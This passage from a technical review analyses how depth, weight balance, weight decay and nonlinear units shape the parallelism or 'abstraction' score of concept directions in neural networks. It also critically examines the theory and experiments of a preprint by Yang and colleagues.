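The right-hand side is the same for every layer, so all the squared gains rise by the same amount and the difference between any two stays constant. If two layers start with squared gains of 0.5 and 0.1, the second is at 2.1 when the first reaches 2.5.

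This is exact only for infinitely small training steps. With a step size η, each squared gain also rises by η²(2λp)²/g_j². This extra rise is larger for the smaller gain, so each step narrows the gap by a small amount proportional to η².

For whole weight matrices, balance means that W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ for neighbouring layers. Yang and colleagues satisfy this in their layer-by-layer simulation by starting every hidden layer as the same constant times an orthogonal matrix (one that preserves all lengths and angles). Ordinary random weights don't satisfy it. In a large square matrix of independent random weights, the squared stretching factors range from almost zero to about four times their average, and the patterns that one layer stretches most are unrelated to those that the next layer stretches most.

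### A head start fades slowly

In the preprint's setting, with an optimal readout and a penalty on the readout alone, an unequal start eventually stops mattering. The preprint doesn't state this, but it follows from its equations. Write each squared gain as g_j² = c_j + H, where c_j is its starting value and H is the growth that all the layers share. From the growth equation for a single gain,

dH/dt = 2γyλ / (1 + γλ)²

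H grows without bound. If it stayed below some limit, λ would stay between two positive numbers and the right-hand side could not fall to zero, so H would eventually pass that limit, which is a contradiction. As H grows, the fixed differences between the c_j become negligible compared with H, and the ratio of any two squared gains tends to 1.

Late in training, λ is close to xH^L and the equation becomes dH/dt ≈ 2y/(γxH^L), which gives

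H^(L+1) ≈ 2(L + 1) · (y/x) · t / γ

Each layer's squared gain is therefore proportional to (y/x)^(1/(L+1)), as in the balanced case, and every hidden layer ends with the score the depth law gives it. This holds for any starting point where the signal and the interaction both have positive strength, as long as the layers' patterns line up.

However, H grows only as the (L + 1)th root of time. With eight hidden layers, doubling H takes 512 times as long. In the earlier example with ratios 0.70 and 0.10, each of the eight layers multiplies the signal's strength by only about 3.8 after 20,000 units of training. An initial gap of 1 between two layers would therefore still be a large part of the total.

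Differences between layers affect the middle layers more than the last one. If one layer is 10% above the average and another is 10% below, their product is 0.99 times its value with equal layers, so the last hidden layer is off by only 1%. A layer between the two would be off by the full 10%. The equal steps from layer to layer are therefore harder to observe than the final score. If a layer starts with the same gain c_j for both modes, a larger c_j also makes its step smaller, because it brings (c_j + H_SC)/(c_j + H_S) closer to 1.

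### When the weights stop growing

Without a penalty, the readout learns by the same rule as the other layers, and the weights stop changing once the network fits its targets. The gaps then become permanent, including the one between the hidden layers and the readout.

With one hidden layer of gain g and a readout of gain r, learning stops when g²r² = y/x. The gap d = g² − r² keeps its starting value, so

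g² = ½(d + √(d² + 4y/x))

If d is large and positive, g² is close to d for every mode, so the hidden layer is a scaled copy of the inputs and has the same score. If d is large and negative, the hidden strength xg² is close to y/|d|, so the hidden layer has the same score as the targets.

In the example with ratios 0.70 and 0.10, let the signal have strength 1 in both the inputs and the targets. The hidden layer ends with a score of 0.22 if d is 3, 0.34 if d is 1, 0.58 if d is 0, 0.75 if d is −1 and 0.80 if d is −3. All five networks have the same depth and compute the same function of the four classes. The inputs score 0.18 and the targets score 0.82, so the starting weights alone can put the hidden layer's score almost anywhere between those two values.

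Deeper networks have the same problem. Suppose every hidden layer starts by passing all modes on unchanged, with a squared gain of 1, and the readout starts at zero. Solving (1 + H)^L · H = y/x for each mode gives the final scores in the last column.

| Hidden layers | Final α, all weight layers balanced | Final α, hidden layers start at 1 and readout at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
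| 4 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Depth still raises the score, but a network with 40 hidden layers and this initialization ends slightly below a balanced network with two. The hidden layers in the last column are perfectly balanced with one another, so they meet the preprint's condition, and only the readout is not balanced with them. With an optimal readout and a penalty on it, the same eight hidden layers would eventually reach a score of 0.78.

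### One function, many geometries

The objection to α as a measure is that it can change while the outputs stay the same, and this also applies to the depth law. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every pair of weight matrices that minimizes the squared error of a linear network with one hidden layer on a given dataset. The first matrix can transform the relevant part of the input almost arbitrarily, apart from some restrictions on how the two matrices fit together.

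They showed how much freedom this leaves with a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task perfectly even though the hidden representations of the items, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. The inner products between those representations contain no information about the hierarchy.

The freedom extends to networks with nonlinear units. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits. They then changed its hidden activity for 1,024 training images until it resembled a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted class of every training image to stay the same.

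Depth alone therefore can't make concept directions parallel, so the depth law must depend on which solutions training selects. Braun and colleagues make no assumption about the learning algorithm and leave open how a network would reach a given solution, so their elephant examples are not evidence that gradient descent produces arbitrary geometries.

Their analysis also identifies two cases in which the table of inner products is unique. The first is the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. In this report's notation, each mode then has hidden strength √(xy), so the interaction ratio is √(ν_Xν_Y), the same as the depth law gives for one hidden layer.

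In the second case, the solution minimizes the squared hidden activity plus the squared readout weights. For one mode with hidden activity h and readout r, the product hr must equal √y, and h² + r² is smallest when h and r are equal. The hidden strength is therefore √y, and the interaction ratio is √ν_Y, regardless of the inputs. With ratios 0.70 and 0.10, the two solutions score 0.58 and 0.52. Swapping the ratios leaves the first score at 0.58 and lowers the second to 0.09. A preference for small solutions therefore determines the score only if it specifies which quantities must be small.

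### What makes one geometry win

Small starting weights are the simplest way to get near balance. At the start, the gap between two squared gains can't exceed the larger of the two, and it never grows. If both squared gains in the one-hidden-layer example start at or below 0.01, the final score is within 0.003 of the balanced value of 0.58. In a deep network, however, small starting weights slow learning because the gains multiply.

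Weight decay on every layer removes the gaps altogether. If the loss includes (μ/2) times the sum of the squared gains, each squared gain obeys

d(g_j²)/dt = 4λp − 2μg_j²

and the difference between two of them shrinks as e^(−2μt). After a time of 1/μ, only 14% of the original gap is left. For networks trained with weight decay for long enough, balance is therefore a consequence of training, even if the start was uneven.

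Noise in the training steps also evens out the layers, but more weakly. Each step narrows the gap between them slightly, by an amount that depends on the square of the error signal, so positive and negative errors both contribute. If the error estimated from each random batch keeps fluctuating after the average error has stopped falling, the layers continue to even out, but only at a rate proportional to η².

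Braun and colleagues study a different kind of noise, added to a network after training. Random noise in the inputs increases the expected loss by an amount that depends only on the product of the two weight matrices, so the increase is the same for all hidden geometries with that product. Performance on new data doesn't distinguish between these geometries either. Random noise in the weights does, because it adds an amount proportional to the squared hidden activity plus the squared readout weights, up to constants. The network most robust to weight noise is therefore the second of their two unique solutions, with the interaction ratio √ν_Y.

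They tested this on the digit networks with eight random starts. They rescaled hidden units, duplicated them or added useless ones while keeping the outputs exactly the same. When they added noise to the weights, test error rose faster in the altered networks than in the originals. Duplication did the least harm because it averages out some of the noise. A learning process that favours robustness to noisy weights would therefore select a definite geometry, but it would be the one in the depth law only if the inputs are uncorrelated.

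### A weight penalty can delete the interaction

Weight decay can remove a weak interaction mode even with one hidden layer, and this gives depth a second way to raise α. Suppose a network has D weight layers, counting the readout, and amplifies a mode by s overall. For a fixed product, the sum of the squared gains is smallest when they are all equal. Each squared gain is then s^(2/D), and the total is

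D · s^(2/D)

*Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (Jacot, 2023) starts from the same formula and adds up the penalties for all the patterns in a linear network. With two weight layers, the penalty for a pattern of gain 0.1 is a tenth of that for a pattern of gain 1. With nine, it is 60%. As D grows, the penalty for each pattern is about D however weak the pattern is, so the total becomes nearly proportional to the number of patterns. Weak patterns become less worth learning because they add nearly as much penalty as strong ones but reduce the error far less.

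How weak is too weak? For one mode, the loss is

½(s√x − √y)² + (μ/2) · D · s^(2/D)

Dropping the mode leaves a loss of y/2. Keeping it is worthwhile only if some gain s gives less than that. The last gain at which this remains possible as μ rises is (D − 2)/(D − 1) times √(y/x), and the corresponding limit on the penalty is

μ_max = f(D) · x^(1/D) · y^(1 − 1/D)

The factor f(D) = ((D − 2)/(D − 1))^((D−2)/D) / (D − 1), with f(2) = 1, is the same for all modes, so it cancels when we divide the interaction's limit by the signal's. The result is ν_X^(1/D) · ν_Y^(1 − 1/D), which is the final interaction ratio in the depth law because D = L + 1. If the targets are more abstract than the inputs, extra layers therefore widen the relative range of penalties that remove the interaction but keep the signal.

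The table again uses the ratios 0.70 and 0.10, with a signal of strength 1 in the inputs and targets. The scores are for the solution with the lowest loss.

| Hidden layers | Penalty μ that deletes the interaction | Penalty μ that also deletes the signal | Final α as μ → 0 | Final α at μ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.265 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1 |
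| 8 | 0.014 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 1 |

At μ = 0.05, the networks with four and eight hidden layers score above their targets. Under the depth law, a fully trained network can't do this without weight decay. An experimenter who used the same weight decay at every depth would see a large benefit from depth, but some of it would arise because the outputs no longer contain the interaction.

The deletion can reverse the effect of depth. If ν_X is 0.10 and ν_Y is 0.70, the depth law gives a score of 0.58 with one hidden layer and 0.28 with eight. With a penalty of 0.08, the best solution scores 0.67 with one hidden layer and 1 with eight.

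Gradient descent may not find the best solution. With more than two weight layers, setting all of a mode's gains to zero always gives a local minimum, because when the gains are small, the error signal reaching each layer shrinks faster than the penalty. At μ = 0.05, a balanced network with four hidden layers learns nothing if its gains start below about 0.37. If they start between 0.37 and 0.64, it learns the signal but loses the interaction. If they start above 0.64, it can keep the interaction too, although dropping it would give a lower loss. With eight hidden layers, the gains have to start above 0.65 for the network to learn even the signal. Small starting weights bring layers close to balance, but they can therefore also stop a deep network with weight decay from learning at all.

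Jacot saw a similar sequence in nonlinear networks trained with a weight penalty on synthetic data that needed two dimensions. As the number of layers increased, the number of substantial patterns in the middle weight matrix fell from three to two, then to one. With more than 25 layers, training failed and all the weights went to zero. Networks often kept more dimensions than the task required, and extra depth seemed to reduce this surplus. If the two necessary dimensions were shape and colour, a surplus third could be their interaction, and removing it would raise α without harming performance on the task. However, Jacot measured the number of dimensions, not the angles between concept directions.

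### Bayesian networks take equal steps too

A Bayesian analysis starts from a probability distribution over all possible weights, gives more probability to those that fit the data, and describes the hidden layers under the resulting distribution. It doesn't follow a network through training, so it has no conserved gaps. This makes it a useful check on whether balance depends on gradient descent.

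If every weight's initial distribution is a bell curve, the most probable weights minimize the error plus a weight penalty. They are therefore balanced and, when the penalty is weak, obey the depth law. *Why bigger is not always better* (2019) reports that in deep linear networks of finite width, learning gradually shapes the last hidden layer's kernel to match that of the outputs. This happens both for the most probable weights and for weights sampled from the distribution. Width doesn't affect the result for the most probable weights, but with sampled weights, the kernels change less as the network gets wider.

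A calculation for one mode shows why. Let each hidden layer have N units and let there be M outputs, both numbers large compared with the number of examples. Before seeing the targets, hidden layer j multiplies the mode's strength by a random factor r_j with an average of 1 and a log-probability of about (N/2)(ln r_j − r_j). The targets contribute −(M/2)(ln λ + y/λ), where y is now the average strength per output. The total is highest when

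r_j − 1 = (M/N) · (y/λ − 1)

for every layer j. The right-hand side doesn't depend on j, so all the layers multiply the strength by the same factor, and the equal logarithmic steps reappear.

The endpoint depends on M/N. If there are as many outputs as hidden units per layer, r equals y/λ, the readout takes a step of the same size as each hidden layer, and the depth law holds exactly. If the hidden layers are ten times as wide as the output, the scores in the usual example are 0.22 with one hidden layer and 0.45 with eight, compared with 0.58 and 0.78 under the law.

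*Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2020) derives a related equation for networks with few outputs and large amounts of data. If each mode has its own output and the hidden layers have at least as many units as there are training examples, the equation reduces to λ = x · u^L, where λ is a kind of average over the distribution and u is one number per mode. The same factor is again applied L times, which supports the assumption of equal steps. The equation doesn't support the assumed endpoint, because the size of u depends on the width, the data and the initial distribution.

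*Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (2024) reports that fitting a single output only multiplies each layer's kernel by a number, which leaves every angle unchanged, but fitting several outputs can change the kernel's shape. These kernels determine the predictions after the hidden weights have been averaged out, so their angles need not match those in the hidden activity.

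At infinite width with a fixed number of outputs, the targets don't affect the hidden kernels. Each hidden kernel is a scaled copy of the input kernel, and the abstraction score stays at α_X however many layers the network has.

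## What nonlinear units change

A hidden layer with nonlinear units has two abstraction scores, one for its preactivations, before the nonlinear function is applied, and one for its activations, after it. Suppose a unit's preactivation is s + c, which is 2 for red squares, 0 for blue squares and red circles, and −2 for blue circles. "Square minus circle" is then 2 in both colours. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so the value for blue circles becomes 0 and the others stay the same. "Square minus circle" is now 2 among red objects but 0 among blue ones, an interaction between shape and colour that the preactivations didn't have.

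A unit whose preactivation is s doesn't have this problem, because after the ReLU it outputs 1 for every square and 0 for every circle, whatever the colour. So the effect of a ReLU on a layer's score depends on how the layer's units mix the concepts.

### Kernels in a very wide layer

Yang and colleagues deal with the mixing by assuming a hidden layer with infinitely many units. They treat each unit's preactivations, one per training example, as a random draw from a multivariate Gaussian with mean zero, whose covariances are the entries of the preactivation kernel. The activation kernel's entry for two examples is then the product of a unit's activations on the two examples, averaged over all units.

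Let q be the preactivation kernel's entry for two examples, let q_d be its entry for an example with itself, and let ρ = q/q_d be their correlation. For ReLU units the activation kernel's entry is

k = (q_d / 2π) · [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)]

This is q_d/2 for identical examples, because half the units output zero on any example. It is 0 when ρ = −1, because two opposite preactivations are never both positive.

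The second nonlinear function is the error function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that closely resembles the tanh function used in many older networks. If the activation is erf(βz), where β sets the steepness, the entry is

k = (2/π) · arcsin(2β²q / (1 + 2β²q_d))

Neural network theory often treats infinite width in the regime that *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (2020) describes. In that regime, a very wide network stays close to its linear approximation around the random starting weights, so its hidden kernels hardly change during training. The preprint uses a different scaling in which training changes the preactivation kernel, which is necessary for α to change.

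### The attenuation law

For any kernel with the symmetry from the measurement section, and one example per class, the abstraction score for shape is

α = (k_shape − k_none) / (k_self − k_colour)

Here k_self is the entry for an example with itself, k_shape is the entry for two examples that share only their shape, k_colour for two that share only their colour, and k_none for two that share neither. Yang and colleagues prove an attenuation law, in which the activations' score equals the preactivations' score times a factor between 0 and 1. The law holds for the error function, ReLU, and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number instead of replacing them with zero.

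The formulas show how large the loss can be. Give the overall mean a strength of 0 in the preactivations, shape and colour a strength of 1 each, and the interaction a strength of 0.25, so that α = 0.60. Up to a common factor, the kernel's entry is 2.25 for an example with itself, −0.25 for two examples that share one property, and −1.75 for two that share neither. The correlations are therefore 1, −0.11 and −0.78. The ReLU formula, divided by its value at ρ = 1, turns them into 1, 0.265 and 0.032, and the new score is

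α = (0.265 − 0.032) / (1 − 0.265) ≈ 0.32

With the same preactivations, a leaky ReLU that halves negative values gives 0.56. The error function gives 0.59 at a moderate steepness (2β²q_d = 1) and 0.46 in the limit where it becomes a jump from −1 to 1.

A ReLU can lower α substantially even when the preactivations are perfectly abstract. Without the interaction in this example, α falls from 1 to 1/(π − 1) ≈ 0.47 after the ReLU, but stays at 1 after the error function. The drop is smaller when the overall mean is stronger. After the ReLU, α is 0.47 if the mean's strength is 0, 0.67 if it is 1, and 0.88 if it is 10. When all four classes share a large component, most units are active for every class or silent for every class, so the layer behaves almost linearly.

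The proof of the law rests on powers of the correlations. Write G, S, C and SC for the strengths of the four modes, and let X = G + C, U = G − C, Y = S + SC and V = S − SC. Up to a common factor, the four entries in the formula for α are

k_self = X + Y, k_colour = X − Y, k_shape = U + V, k_none = U − V

so α = V/Y. Now replace every entry by its cube. The numerator becomes 6U²V + 2V³ and the denominator 6X²Y + 2Y³. Strengths are never negative, so U is no larger than X in size and V no larger than Y. Each term of the numerator is therefore at most V/Y times the matching term of the denominator, and the new score is no larger in size than the old one. The same comparison works for every whole power. The curves for ReLU and the error function are sums of such powers with no negative coefficients, which makes the activations' score a weighted average of the scores for the separate powers. Both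 curves also rise with ρ, so the score keeps its sign.

Yang and colleagues conjecture that the law holds for more nonlinear functions. A theorem in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* (2016) comes close to proving this. For any activation function, the coefficients of these powers are squares, so none is negative. In this wide-layer setting, no function that acts on each unit separately can therefore increase the size of α, though it could still change the sign. If each unit squares its preactivation, the score in the worked example goes from 0.60 to −0.60.

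### What the bell curve leaves out

A layer with specialized units can violate the law. Suppose one unit has the preactivation s and another has sc − 2. Before the ReLU, "square minus circle" is (2, 2) among red objects and (2, −2) among blue ones, so α is 0. The second unit's preactivation is always negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and α rises to 1. Assuming a bell curve rules out this arrangement because every unit is then a random mixture of the same modes.

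In a linear network, gradient descent multiplies every unit's preactivations by the same matrix, so preactivations that start out normally distributed stay that way. A ReLU unit learns only from the examples that activate it, and these differ from unit to unit, so training may well produce specialized units. The theory nevertheless assumes that preactivations are normally distributed throughout training.

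This probably explains an apparent conflict with the theorem of Wang, Johnston and Fusi, in which the best ReLU networks reach a parallelism score of 1. The wide-layer formulas give at most 0.47 after the ReLU if shape and colour are equally strong and the preactivations have no overall mean. Units devoted to s, −s, c and −c would score 1 after the ReLU, but their preactivations don't follow the bell curve that the formulas assume. The attenuation law is therefore most reliable for layers whose units mix concepts at random, and it isn't a general fact about ReLU.

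### Where training ends

In the linear theory, a mode's relative growth rate is its strength in the inputs times a factor that depends on its strength in the targets. With nonlinear units, a more complicated kernel replaces the targets. For ReLU units, this kernel weights each pair of examples by the chance that a unit is active on both, and includes a diagonal correction.

The weighting mixes the modes. If a unit is active only on red squares, it learns only from them, so its weights move towards the average red square, including its interaction part. A network can therefore learn interaction in its preactivations even if the targets contain none.

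Error-function networks stay closer to the linear law. Yang and colleagues show that the final preactivation score differs from the linear prediction by an amount of order β² + 1/(γβ²), where 1/γ is the strength of the readout penalty. The difference vanishes if the function is nearly linear and the penalty is weak enough. Their derivation assumes that the preactivations stay moderate, which isn't obvious because hidden activity grows without limit in the linear theory.

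ReLU changes the endpoint much more. Yang and colleagues solve the case where shape and colour are equally strong and the targets and starting preactivations both have zero overall mean. If the targets contain no interaction, a linear network ends at α = 1 for any inputs in which the signal is present, but a ReLU network's preactivations reach α = 1 only if ν_X is at most 1, meaning the score of the inputs isn't negative.

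The threshold comes from comparing growth rates. When the preactivations are almost perfectly abstract, the modified target kernel is equally strong for the signal and the interaction. The interaction's relative growth rate is then ν_X times the signal's. If ν_X is below 1, the interaction falls behind and the score goes to 1. If ν_X is above 1, the interaction catches up, and the two settle where

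ν_X = (2π − θ − sin θ) / (θ − sin θ), α = −(1 + 3 cos θ) / (3 + cos θ)

with cos θ the correlation between the preactivations of two classes that share neither shape nor colour. Solving these equations, and then applying the ReLU formula to the result, gives the final scores for targets without interaction:

| ν_X | α of the inputs | Linear network | ReLU, preactivations | ReLU, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
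| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 10 | −0.82 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.37 |
| 100 | −0.98 | 1 | −0.88 | −0.81 |

As ν_X grows without limit, the preactivation score approaches −1. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by ω, raises the threshold to 1 + 4ω/(1 − ω)². The threshold is then 1.04 for ω = 0.01 and 9 for ω = 0.5.

Interaction in the inputs and interaction in the targets also have different effects in ReLU networks. With ratios of 2 and 0.1, a linear network with one hidden layer ends with a score of 0.38, whichever ratio belongs to the inputs. Solving the preprint's ReLU equation numerically gives a preactivation score of 0.20 when the larger ratio belongs to the inputs and 1 when it belongs to the targets. In the second case, the ReLU can produce the interaction that the targets require, so the preactivations need not contain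 any.

Yang and colleagues conjecture that this is why ReLU-like functions do well at tasks like next-word prediction, where nobody can design clean targets. After the ReLU, the two scores are 0.12 and 0.47, so there would still be plenty of interaction in the activations that a probe reads.

The simulations of finite networks test only the milder nonlinearities. One uses 512 leaky ReLU units with ω = 0.5, for which the theory predicts a final score of 0.65, compared with 0.61 for a linear network. The other uses 2,048 error-function units with β = 0.1, which are nearly linear over the usual range. Neither simulation covers pure ReLU, for which the bell-curve assumption is most doubtful.

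### Experiments with tanh and ReLU

Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) had already found the same contrast in trained networks, in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*. Their basic task has four clusters of inputs with randomly placed centres. A network with one hidden layer learns to label the first two clusters differently from the other two. Their parallelism score averages the cosine over pairs of contexts, so with two contexts it equals α.

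Both tanh and ReLU networks learnt the task well. Tanh networks ended with high parallelism scores and a hidden geometry close to that of the labels, while ReLU networks kept more of the input geometry. During training, linear probes for groupings that the network had not learnt became more accurate in the ReLU networks and less accurate in the tanh networks, although their accuracy remained high in both.

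The explanation lies in how one unit learns. The change in its input weights is a sum over the examples,

Δw = Σ ε_i · f′(w · x_i) · x_i

where ε_i is the example's error times the unit's output weight, and f′ is the slope of the nonlinear function at the unit's current preactivation. For ReLU the slope is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is silent. A unit that starts out slightly more responsive to one of the two clusters with its preferred label therefore learns more from that cluster and becomes still more responsive to it. For tanh the slope is small where the unit already responds strongly, so the unit learns more from the cluster it has neglected.

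Alleman and colleagues then asked whether tanh matters because it is nearly linear and symmetric around zero or because it flattens out at both ends. When they capped the ReLU at 1, so that it flattened at both ends but was still asymmetric around zero, the networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting the ReLU sideways, so that it was linear around zero, moved the hidden geometry only modestly towards the targets.

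That result fits poorly with the preprint's explanation. Yang and colleagues say their theory accounts for the difference between tanh and ReLU, and it does predict the direction of that difference. But in their proof, the error function follows the linear law because it is almost linear, whereas a ReLU cut off at 1 is far from linear and still had nearly the full effect. Flattening at the top seems to matter because it keeps units from specializing, and a theory that assumes a bell curve throughout can't describe specialization.

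Another experiment by Alleman and colleagues is closer to the preprint's setting, because the network learns two labels, corresponding to shape and colour. The inputs are four unrelated clusters, for which ν_X is about 1. The tanh networks again followed the targets more closely than the ReLU networks did. In the ReLU networks, roughly half the units (those connected to both outputs) came to respond mainly to one of the four clusters. This is the four-number code from the background section, and it appeared even though the targets are perfectly abstract.

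However, neither tanh nor ReLU networks developed a high parallelism score when the correct label was the exclusive-or of two input properties. Training with enough noise also made tanh networks switch rather suddenly to a geometry like that of the inputs, whereas ReLU networks changed much less. The scores fell when networks were trained on many labels at once, as one would expect, since those targets are themselves less abstract.

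Alleman and colleagues repeated the comparison in networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers, on tasks that no linear network can solve. The last layer was again closer to the targets with tanh than with ReLU, especially on the harder task. They measured closeness by the similarity between the hidden and target kernels, which isn't the same as α. The contrast also appeared in a small convolutional network and ResNet-18 on two standard sets of photographs, though its size varied. For the image tests, they merged the ten classes into five pairs to compute a parallelism score.

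### Removing the nonlinearity from a transformer

The attenuation law suggests that if the nonlinear function lowers α, removing it should make a concept direction transfer better. Yang and colleagues tested this on two pretrained transformers, models built from blocks that each add to the values in a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each block includes a small feed-forward network, which typically uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. They replaced the GELU in one block with a linear function, ran the model again without retraining, and measured α just after that block.

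They first tested DINOv3, an image model from Meta with 24 blocks, on 4,000 pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres. When they changed one block at a time, the score for shape rose or stayed the same in all 24 cases. The unmodified model's score also rises across its layers, a separate result that a later section covers.

The second was Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google. The concepts were 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, each with 80 word pairs. The score was the cosine between the differences for two word pairs, averaged over all 3,160 combinations. It rose for every concept, and its mean rose from 0.207 to 0.242. The researchers also trained a linear probe on 40 word pairs to tell the two languages apart, and tested it on the other 40. Mean accuracy rose from 0.944 to 0.953. Only French–Spanish got worse, falling from 0.850 to 0.838.

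The gain in accuracy is tiny. Each test set has 80 words, so the fall for French–Spanish is a single word, and the net gain across all 18 concepts is about 13 words out of 1,440. Fifteen of the concepts involve English, so they aren't independent trials either. The rise in α is more convincing because it is so uniform, but at 0.242 the differences for two typical word pairs are still about 76 degrees apart.

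The language result also comes from the final block alone. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that concept directions in language models turn a great deal as they form, with an average cosine of 0.285 between the starting and final directions. A gain at the last block may therefore be weak evidence about the middle layers, where people often steer models. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that, for the language model Pythia, standard software returns the last block's activity after an extra normalization step, whereas a change to the block acts before that step. If the same is true of the Gemma measurement, its scores describe the normalized activity, and normalization can change a cosine.

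It is also unclear how directly the test bears on the law, which compares one layer before and after its nonlinear function. In the test, the changed activity passes through another weight matrix and is added to the earlier blocks' output in the stream. Removing the GELU changes both the size and the geometry of the block's contribution, and either change could affect α. In Gemma, the GELU is also part of a gate that multiplies a second set of numbers. Removing only the GELU apparently leaves that multiplication in place, so the block is still nonlinear. Yang and colleagues describe no control that deletes the feed-forward step or rescales its output to the original size, though either would be useful. No independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

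### Attenuation and depth

With untrained weights, deeper networks have less consistent concept directions, because each nonlinear step weakens α. As *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) notes, the formula for a wide ReLU layer can be applied once per layer. Random weights in a wide layer just rescale the kernel, so only the ReLUs change α. Starting from 0.60 in the first layer's preactivations, α falls to 0.32 after one ReLU, 0.24 after two and 0.19 after three, and it tends to 0 as depth increases.

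Trained networks can show the opposite pattern. In an experiment described in the next section, small image networks with ReLU units had higher scores after training when they had more layers. The preprint's theory of nonlinear units covers only a single hidden layer, so it can't explain how the two findings are related. Yang and colleagues list the difficulty of extending the theory to deep nonlinear networks among its main limitations.

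Part of the answer must be the weight matrices, which the attenuation law leaves out. After each nonlinear step, the next matrix can strengthen the signal relative to the interaction. But lifting α from 0.32 back to 0.60 takes a step of 0.37 on the arctanh scale, nearly twice the 0.195 step per layer in the main example's balanced linear network with four hidden layers. The depth law for linear networks therefore can't be extended to ReLU networks just by multiplying it by an attenuation factor.

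The losses also get smaller in later layers. In the untrained network, the first ReLU multiplies the score by 0.53, the second by 0.75 and the third by 0.82. ReLU activations are never negative, so all classes share a large common component, and later layers behave more like linear ones. Residual connections, as in transformers and ResNets, also help, because much of the signal bypasses the nonlinear function.

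More importantly, the law pulls scores towards zero, which improves negative scores. Suppose a network has to learn shape from the code (c, sc), which has a score of −1 and no signal mode for a linear network to amplify. A wide ReLU layer with random weights raises the score to −0.47. Its activations contain some signal, which the next weight matrix can amplify. In tasks like this one, depth can help because of the nonlinear functions, an effect the linear theory does not cover.

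Other theories might help fill the gap. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) exactly describes learning in gated deep linear networks, which can compute nonlinear functions because gates control which pathways carry information. *When Representations Align* (2024) proposes a theory of how representations develop in deep networks with a range of activation functions and architectures. A theory for the present question would have to predict how much each trained matrix raises α and how much each nonlinear step then lowers it, without assuming that the units stay random mixtures.

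## Experiments that compare shallower and deeper networks

Yang and colleagues had no theory for deep nonlinear networks, so they tested the effect of depth by experiment. They trained small image networks of four depths and found that the final abstraction score for shape in the last layer rose with depth. This trend agrees in direction with the linear theory, but several other things changed along with the number of layers.

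### The residual networks

The pictures come from 3dshapes, a collection of computer-generated images of single objects. The researchers used only red and blue cubes and spheres, and let the object's size, its orientation, the floor colour and the wall colour vary at random.

Each network starts with a convolution, a layer that applies the same small filters at every position in the picture. It then has 2, 4, 6 or 8 residual blocks. A block applies two more convolutions with a ReLU between them, adds the result to its input, and applies another ReLU. Every convolution has 32 filters of 3 × 3 pixels. The researchers averaged the last block's activity over all positions to get 32 numbers per picture, and measured the α of this representation. They trained 20 networks of each depth from different random seeds for 50 passes through the training pictures.

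The targets contain shape and colour at strength 1 and their interaction at strength 0.25, so α_Y is 0.6. Under the depth law, this is the ceiling if the inputs are less abstract than the targets. These networks could exceed it because they are nonlinear and may not have finished training. Yang and colleagues present the scores in a graph and claim only qualitative agreement with the theory.

The rise that the linear law predicts depends on α_X and on what counts as a layer. If the varied floors and walls average out to mid-grey, the earlier calculation for evenly coloured objects gives an α_X of about −0.33. Yang and colleagues count blocks, but each block contains two weight layers.

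| Residual blocks | Predicted final α, counting each block as a hidden layer | Predicted final α, counting each convolution as a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The predicted gain from six extra blocks is 0.19 by one count and 0.08 by the other. Neither figure accounts for the ReLUs or the residual connections, which let activity pass through a block without amplification. This kind of experiment can therefore provide much stronger evidence for the sign of the effect than for its size.

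### What else changed with depth

The deeper networks had more weights. A block of this width has about 18,400, so the total grows from about 38,000 with two blocks to about 148,000 with eight. A larger network might score higher for reasons unrelated to depth.

Depth also increased the area of the picture that each unit responds to. If the filters move one pixel at a time, a unit responds to a patch 11 pixels wide after two blocks and 35 pixels wide after eight. The pictures are 64 pixels wide, so the shallowest networks may have had to tell cubes from spheres by small pieces of edge and shading, which look different on red and blue objects. The linear theory has no equivalent of this increase in area, which could raise α by itself.

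The length of training is a bigger worry because the preprint gives two dataset sizes for the depth comparison, 100 pictures per class in the appendix and 1,000 in the figure caption. With batches of 128 pictures and a fifth of the data held out for testing, 50 passes amount to about 150 training steps in the first case and 1,250 in the second. In the linear theory, either a shallow or a deep network can score higher when both train for the same limited time, so a comparison after 150 steps might reveal little about where the scores would settle.

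The smaller dataset would also make the class averages noisier, because the red cubes would by chance have somewhat different floor and wall colours from the red spheres. If deeper networks suppress these colours more strongly, the sampling bias described in the section on measurement would lower their scores less than those of shallower networks.

Weight decay can't explain the result, because it was set to 10⁻⁸, far too weak to matter in so short a run. With 20 seeds per depth, the trend is also unlikely to be an accident of the starting weights. The main limitation is that the experiment used only one dataset, one pair of concepts and one value of ν_Y. It does not test the theory's most distinctive prediction, which is that depth lowers the score when the targets are less abstract than the inputs.

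### Starting scale and the course of training

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the depth at two blocks and varied the size of the starting weights. They used 1,000 pictures per class, targets with almost no interaction (ν_Y = 0.01), and starting variances of 0.03, 0.3, 3 and 30, again with 20 seeds each. The highest α reached during training fell as the variance rose, as the theory of the early peak predicts.

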